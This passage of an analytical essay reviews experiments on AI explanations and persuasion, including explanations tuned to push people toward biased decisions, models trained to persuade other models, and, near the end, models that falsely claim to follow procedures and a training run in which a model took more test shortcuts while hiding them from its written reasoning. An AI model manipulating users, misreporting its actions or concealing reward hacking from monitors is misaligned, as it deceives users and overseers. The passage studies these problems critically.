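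Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. In an invented example, "The city has heavy traffic" doesn't establish that the city has banned bicycles. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanations were invalid than when they were valid. For true headlines, invalid logic made no significant difference.

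This protection wouldn't help against a developer that selects which true and relevant facts to show, as in the example of the clinician who saw two of five signs. The study also used a very old model, and current models would make fewer obvious logical mistakes.

### Explanations chosen for their effect

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) came closest to acting like the developer in the theory, who predicts how users will respond before choosing what to show them. They first recorded how 272 people made decisions in four tasks after seeing an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature or word had contributed to it. They fitted a model to these records that predicted 65% to 79% of people's decisions, depending on the task. They then used the model to find the scores most likely to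 lead people to whichever decision the researchers wanted.

They tested the results on another 1,189 people, who each decided 15 cases. Of these, 603 saw ordinary explanations from SHAP or LIME, 310 saw explanations chosen to make their decisions unfair to a particular group, and 276 saw explanations chosen to make their decisions more accurate. Everyone saw the same AI recommendation for a given case, and the altered scores, taken together, always supported it.

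| Task | What the harmful explanations pushed people to decide | Were decisions less fair? | Did helpful explanations raise accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Yes for men, no for women | Yes | Yes |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | Yes for Black defendants, no for white ones | Yes | Yes |
| Is this text biased? | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if it leans Republican | Yes | Yes |
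| Is this text toxic? | Yes if its target is white, no if its target is Black | Possibly (p < 0.1) | No |

Li and Yin measured unfairness in two ways: the difference between groups in how often people wrongly answered yes, and the difference in how often they wrongly answered no. The harmful explanations significantly widened the difference in wrong yes answers in the first two tasks, and widened the difference in wrong no answers in the third. The helpful explanations probably made no difference in the toxicity task because people already got more than 80% of those cases right.

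Participants rated the altered explanations as highly as the ordinary ones on six measures, including transparency, usefulness and trust. Li and Yin conclude that people generally can't detect the manipulation. That goes slightly further than the evidence, since each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. The ratings do show that user satisfaction is a poor test of whether an explanation serves the user, because participants rated the explanations that made them discriminate as highly as those that helped them.

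Fitting the model required records from fewer than a hundred people per task. Yu and colleagues had similar success with product inspections in the laboratory, but their buyers knew how reliable the inspection was, whereas people here had no way to know how reliable a high score for "age" or "occupation" was.

The altered scores didn't accurately describe the AI model. Li and Yin produced them without access to it, so a lender that did the same would be inventing reasons, which European and American law forbids. A lender could instead use a model of its applicants to choose among the hundred or more true counterfactuals that Bordt and colleagues found for each person. How much influence the lender would keep if it used only true counterfactuals is unknown.

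### Users who know what the developer wants

To test whether real users are sophisticated enough to ask why a developer chose an explanation, researchers would need a developer whose interests conflict with the users' and would have to tell the users about the conflict. The table compares the experiments, including Caglar and colleagues' study of the robot that steered people past advertisements, on these two points.

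| Experiment | Purpose of the explanations | Did users know the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive wording | To argue for the AI's real prediction | No |
| AI diagnosis | To give reasons for the AI's advice | No hidden purpose |
| Bail model | To win trust for a biased model | No |
| News headlines | To inform or to deceive | Only afterwards |
| Explanations chosen for their effect | To make decisions unfair, or more accurate | No |
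| Robot and advertisements | To account for a route past the ads | Yes, in one group |

Li and Yin, and Danry and colleagues, varied the purpose of the explanations but hid it from participants. Caglar and colleagues revealed the designer's goal, but participants lost very little by serving it. Strategic scepticism, meaning that a user discounts an explanation because of what the developer gains, therefore remains untested for AI explanations where the user's and developer's interests seriously conflict.

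Users also had little chance to learn the explanation policy. Participants in the experiment on persuasive wording had the best chance, because they learned the right answer after each of their 20 decisions. This feedback could teach them how often the AI was wrong, but not how someone had chosen the explanations. By contrast, receivers in the laboratory games could see the sender's plan, and they responded to how firmly the sender was committed to it.

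These gaps limit how well the experiments can test the theory. The standard model predicts how people respond to an explanation policy they understand, so it makes no firm prediction about participants who don't know the policy. Participants who believe a deceptive explanation may be naive, or they may reasonably assume that a university study would give them honest information. A customer has less reason to assume that a sales assistant's explanations are honest.

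The clinic example suggests how researchers could test this. They could show every participant the same "clear signs" explanations and divide them into three groups:

1. The first group learns nothing about the developer.
2. The second learns that the developer earns a fee for each treatment and can show "clear signs" whenever it likes.
3. The third learns about the fee and the original clinic policy, and that this policy binds the developer.

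A sophisticated user should ignore the explanation in the second group, where it is cheap talk, but act on it in the third. A naive user would behave the same in all three groups. If people in the second and third groups became equally suspicious, they would be reacting to the fee without working out what the rule implies. Disclosing a conflict of interest might then make people more cautious without helping them judge the evidence.

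### Choosing not to see the explanation

The experiments so far gave participants explanations without their asking. In practice, users often have to ask for an explanation and may prefer not to. Chan (2026) studied this choice in *Preference for Explainable AI*, with online participants acting as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided on real $10,000 loans to two borrowers, one whom an AI had rated low risk and one it had rated high risk. The study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), set a target of 2,500 participants and specified that a participant's answers would determine the lender's decision if the researcher drew that participant at random.

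According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants with a stake in repayment were more likely than the others to look at the ratings, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

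These participants were avoiding learning that the AI had marked a borrower down for being a woman or not being white, not simply saving themselves the effort of reading. The difference between the two groups almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. It also shrank when the explanation was described as purely financial.

When an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, participants were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, against the AI's recommendation. A participant who didn't look at the explanation could follow the recommendation and protect her bonus without knowingly discriminating. Chan describes this avoidance as willful ignorance.

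Other participants didn't accept ignorance as an excuse. They could pay a small amount to reduce someone else's bonus, and on average they took 13.3% of the earnings of people who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. Altiorem reports that penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

In the standard models, a user has no reason to refuse a free explanation because she cares only about the results of her decision. Chan's participants seem to have cared about what they knew when they decided. If real loan officers share this concern, a vendor could offer a full and honest explanation behind a button and rely on the clients with the most at stake not to press it. The experiment doesn't test this strategy, since it varied what users stood to gain and not what the vendor did.

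People can also undervalue an explanation when they have no moral reason to avoid it. In Chan's second experiment, participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. In one case, the AI rated the borrower as a high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

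This should have made the explanation more valuable. Participants who knew about the certificate needed the explanation to tell whether the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap. If it had, its rating was probably too pessimistic. If it had some other reason, the rating could stand. Yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, as if knowing about the certificate made them feel they needed the explanation less. When Chan guided participants through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

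## Studies of how language models explain and persuade

In most of the experiments above, researchers decided what the AI's explanations would argue for. When a language model answers ordinary users, nobody makes that decision case by case. An explanation policy still exists, because the model's training and instructions determine how likely it is to write a given text in each case. But nobody has announced this policy, and even the developer couldn't write it down.

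Free text also makes the policy hard to learn from experience. A clinician who has seen "clear signs" 60 times can check how many of those patients needed treatment. If the software writes a new paragraph for every patient, she never sees the same explanation twice. She would have to group the paragraphs by how strongly they recommend treatment, and the share of patients she found needed treatment would depend on how she grouped them. In theory, if a user is rational and knows the policy, the developer never needs more messages than the user has actions, so a larger choice of messages gives the developer no extra power. But real users also respond to wording, as the students guessing the colour of a ball did.

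The developer's objective may enter through training. Developers commonly have people or other models rate a language model's answers, then adjust the model to write answers that get better ratings. If raters prefer explanations that convince them, this training will favour convincing explanations even if nobody meant to persuade. The rating would then correspond to the clinic developer's fee. Researchers have so far tested only parts of this approval-training hypothesis.

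### Training one model to persuade another

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* built a game from 475 debatable claims, taken from debate websites and earlier research on persuasion. The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. It rated a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), read the sender's argument, and then rated the claim again. The sender's gain was the increase in the receiver's rating. Some games lasted one round and others three.

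| Sender | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The last two rows come from the second part of the study. The researchers trained a very small model on about 2,700 cases by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score. The score was how far the receiver moved. The trained model still did much worse than DeepSeek-R1 against Llama, but it also improved against Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which it hadn't trained with. In one-round games it roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 against both, with gains of 1.45 and 1.48 against Mistral-7B and 0.71 each against Qwen2.5-7B.

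The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. Even before training, the small model moved Mistral by 1.21 points in one round, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama.

The paper defines the best possible gain using the concave closure, but its main results measure gains only from the receiver's starting position, so they don't show how close any model came to the optimum. If the receiver always states the point on the scale nearest to its average estimate, the average gain has a rough limit of one point. This is because Bayes plausibility keeps the estimate the same on average, and rounding can put the stated position at most half a point below the estimate before the argument and half a point above it afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points against Llama, and every sender tested against Mistral gained more than one point. A receiver with a different rule, such as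 jumping straight from "oppose" to "support" at some threshold, could move further, but the simplest reading is that these receivers were easier to persuade than a Bayesian would have been.

The researchers also had 45 people review 149 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 persuading Llama, and the reviewers judged the changes in Llama's position reasonable in direction and size. Their judgments don't show that Llama followed Bayes' rule, since people who themselves overreact to arguments would find Llama's overreactions reasonable.

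The results matched the theory better in two looser comparisons. Gains tended to be larger when the receiver began with medium to high confidence in the claim, while in theory they should be largest at intermediate beliefs. Larger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were adapting what they disclosed. This is weak evidence, because a model can vary its wording without disclosing anything new.

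The sender in this game does not announce or commit to a policy, so the game is closer to cheap talk than to Bayesian persuasion. The receiver was also frozen during training, so it could not learn to discount the sender's messages. Reinforcement learning against a fixed receiver therefore rewards a model for exploiting that receiver's habits, as the clinic developer would exploit a clinician who believed every flag. There is no particular reason to expect this training to lead to the Bayesian optimum.

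### A persuader that states its own odds of lying

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, tried to supply the missing policy within the conversation. The persuader knows which of two states is true and tells the listener how honest to assume the persuader is. In one illustration, a car seller tells the buyer to assume an 80% chance that he would lie if the car were bad. He then describes the car and reasons that she should buy it.

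Suppose, as in the clinic example, that 30% of the cars are good and the buyer needs at least a 50% chance of a good one to buy. If she believes that the seller praises every good car and 80% of bad ones, his praise raises her probability to only 30/86, or 35%. If she believes his claim that he praises only 3 in 7 bad cars, her probability rises to 50% and she buys. The rates the seller states can therefore decide the sale, and the method of He and colleagues chooses them to make acceptance as likely as possible.

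They tested the method on 100 scenarios, using eight models as persuaders and five as listeners. Some listeners received definitions of Bayesian persuasion concepts. The table shows how often listeners accepted when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and had access to their priors and payoffs.

| Method | Listener has the definitions | Listener doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasion | 42% | 73% |
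| Emotional and other rhetorical appeals | 48% | 63% |
| Stated odds, in everyday language | 84% | 81% |
| Stated odds, with calculations | 99% | 97% |

The definitions made listeners more resistant to ordinary persuasion but not to a persuader that stated its odds. The listeners may have checked the persuader's calculation without questioning where its numbers came from.

When neither side was given the priors and payoffs, stating the odds helped less. In that setting, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 96% of the time with everyday language, 87% with calculations and 84% with ordinary persuasion. The smallest persuader, Qwen3-0.6B, initially did no better with calculations than without them. After training on about 1,700 successful dialogues written by DeepSeek-V3.1, its success rate with calculations in the first setting rose from 51% to 95%.

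The persuader states its odds after learning the truth, and nothing makes it keep to them. A seller with a bad car would want to give the same speech as a seller with a good one. If every seller did so, the speech should leave the buyer's probability that the car is good at 30%, although the calculation in the speech gives 50%. The stated policy is therefore cheap talk unless there is an outside record of how often such speeches turn out to be false.

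Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gives another reason not to trust a model's account of its own procedure. Users told six models to open each of a set of files individually, without scripts or helpers. The models failed to comply in all 60 sessions under the standard instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure all ten times but never followed it. When Shin removed the tools that allowed the shortcut, compliance rose to 75%. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied.

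Shin claims to prove that this gap is inevitable when training rewards text without checking behaviour. Such training gives a model no reason to keep its promise, but the model could still keep it, and the models complied 97% of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail. The experiments still show that an entirely convincing account of a model's actions can contradict the log. The equivalent check for a stated explanation policy would compare the promised odds with the outcomes.

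### Persuasive techniques in everyday conversations

The models in these games had instructions to persuade, but Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasion in conversations where nobody had asked for it. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects, and turned each into a one-sentence question. Five models answered: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. A model also played the user, replying in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for advice. They ran each combination with two sets of instructions, one of which told the answering model to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

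Another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. When the models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69% of replies, followed by framing, in 34%. For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same Reddit posts. Of these, 63% contained a technique and 23% appealed to logic. People relied on negative emotions and personal experience more than the models did.

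These figures reflect style more than influence. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive. Appeals to logic were most common, at 82%, on the forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the measure partly counts explaining as persuading. Longer replies also have more room for techniques. If every sentence had a 10% chance of containing one, a ten-sentence comment would contain at least one 65% of the time and a fifty-sentence reply 99.5% of the time. Length alone could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one in the audit.

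The labels were uncertain, although two experts who labelled 53 model replies agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that the experts disagreed more about the rarer techniques.

The audit also didn't measure whether the models were pushing users towards any particular conclusion. A persuader with a goal would probably change tactics when a user argued back, but the models used much the same mix of techniques across the 15 styles. The mix varied more by topic. In conversations about mental health, 53% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall. The models' ordinary replies also differed noticeably from their deliberate attempts at persuasion. When they were instructed to persuade, framing became 18 percentage points more common, while prompts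 for users to reflect fell by 18 points to under 4%.

### A training run that taught a model to keep quiet

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model reached its result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the training process could see this reasoning and directly influence it. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts and how often its reasoning mentioned them. A model takes a shortcut when it earns a high score without really doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises its tests instead of solving the problem.

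During this run, which was not part of any production model, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it left out of its written reasoning rose from 11 to 46, so anyone relying on that reasoning would have seen the number of shortcuts fall from 89 to 80.

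The change also made reasoning that mentioned no shortcut weaker evidence of an honest solution. If 20% of solutions used shortcuts at the start (Google's figures don't include this rate), 2.7% of the solutions whose reasoning mentioned no shortcut would have used one. By the end, that share would have risen to 10.9%. The training had led the model to pool more of its dishonest solutions with its honest ones, without anyone having to plan it.

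In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the extra shortcuts, which might have appeared anyway. The run therefore supports the limited claim that rewarding how an account looks can change what a model discloses without improving what it does.

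Misleading accounts may also have causes other than pressure on the content of the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that took shortcuts while their written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from the way it wrote before. The penalty might therefore keep the reasoning sounding honest after the model's behaviour has changed.

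### Does training for approval produce persuasion?

Google's run applied training pressure to reasoning that developers read, and the trained Llama model was trying to persuade another model. Neither study tested whether ordinary approval training makes explanations more persuasive to people. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), where they measured people's opinions after different stages of a model's training.

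The researchers started with a small Llama model and trained it on conspiracy websites, because it would otherwise refuse requests to be more persuasive. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, training the model on pairs of texts to favour the one that had changed readers' opinions more in an earlier study. In the experiment, 835 Americans gave their opinions on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, before and after reading a text on each.

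| Text | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, then trained to imitate persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then trained on preferences | 0.185 |

Training the model to imitate arguments made it clearly more persuasive, and further training on preferences added no detectable gain. This counts against the idea that a model must be optimized for people's reactions to write persuasively. But the averages and their spread are compatible with preference training having added up to about 0.06, which is most of the gain from imitation. The preference pairs also came from the same collection of arguments used for imitation, so the model may have had little left to learn. In commercial approval training, the model usually writes new answers for raters to score, which gives it more room to discover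 what works.

Simpler explanations than persuasion could also produce much of what users see. They make different predictions.

| Account | Which way explanations lean | What would change them |
|---|---|---|
| Training for persuasion | Towards whatever earns a better rating | Different raters or a different reward |
| Error | No consistent direction | A more accurate model |
| Imitation | Towards the style of the texts the model learned from | Different texts |
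| Flattery | Towards what the user already thinks | A user with a different opinion |

Error can explain the wrong diagnoses that GPT-4o defended to medical students, since it had no known incentive to favour any particular diagnosis. Imitation fits Dalmiere and colleagues' results and much of the audit, because explanatory writing contains many appeals to logic. The audit gives some evidence against a simple version of the approval account, because the human comments had also been selected for approval, yet they used far fewer appeals to logic. Approval therefore doesn't always favour the models' style, although Reddit voters and the people who rate AI answers may have different tastes.

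Flattery is harder to separate from persuasion, because it may be the best way to win raters' approval if they prefer answers that agree with them. It still differs from what the clinic developer does, because a flatterer would tell a clinician who opposed treatment that she was right, and the developer would lose a fee.

To show that approval training produces the explanations the theory describes, researchers would have to compare copies of one model that differ only in this training, using cases with known answers and people who make real decisions after reading the explanations. If the hypothesis is right, readers of the approval-trained copy's explanations should take the rewarded action more often without deciding correctly more often. To show that the explanations are optimal, researchers would also have to find that the model pools weak cases with strong ones up to the point where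 users are only just persuaded, and that it pools fewer weak cases after training with more demanding raters. There would be no reason to expect that adjustment if the explanations resulted only from error or imitation.

Even then, the objective would be the raters' approval, which may differ from the developer's profit. Raters usually judge a text without having to act on it. If they like cautious explanations, training will produce them even when the developer would earn more from a confident recommendation.
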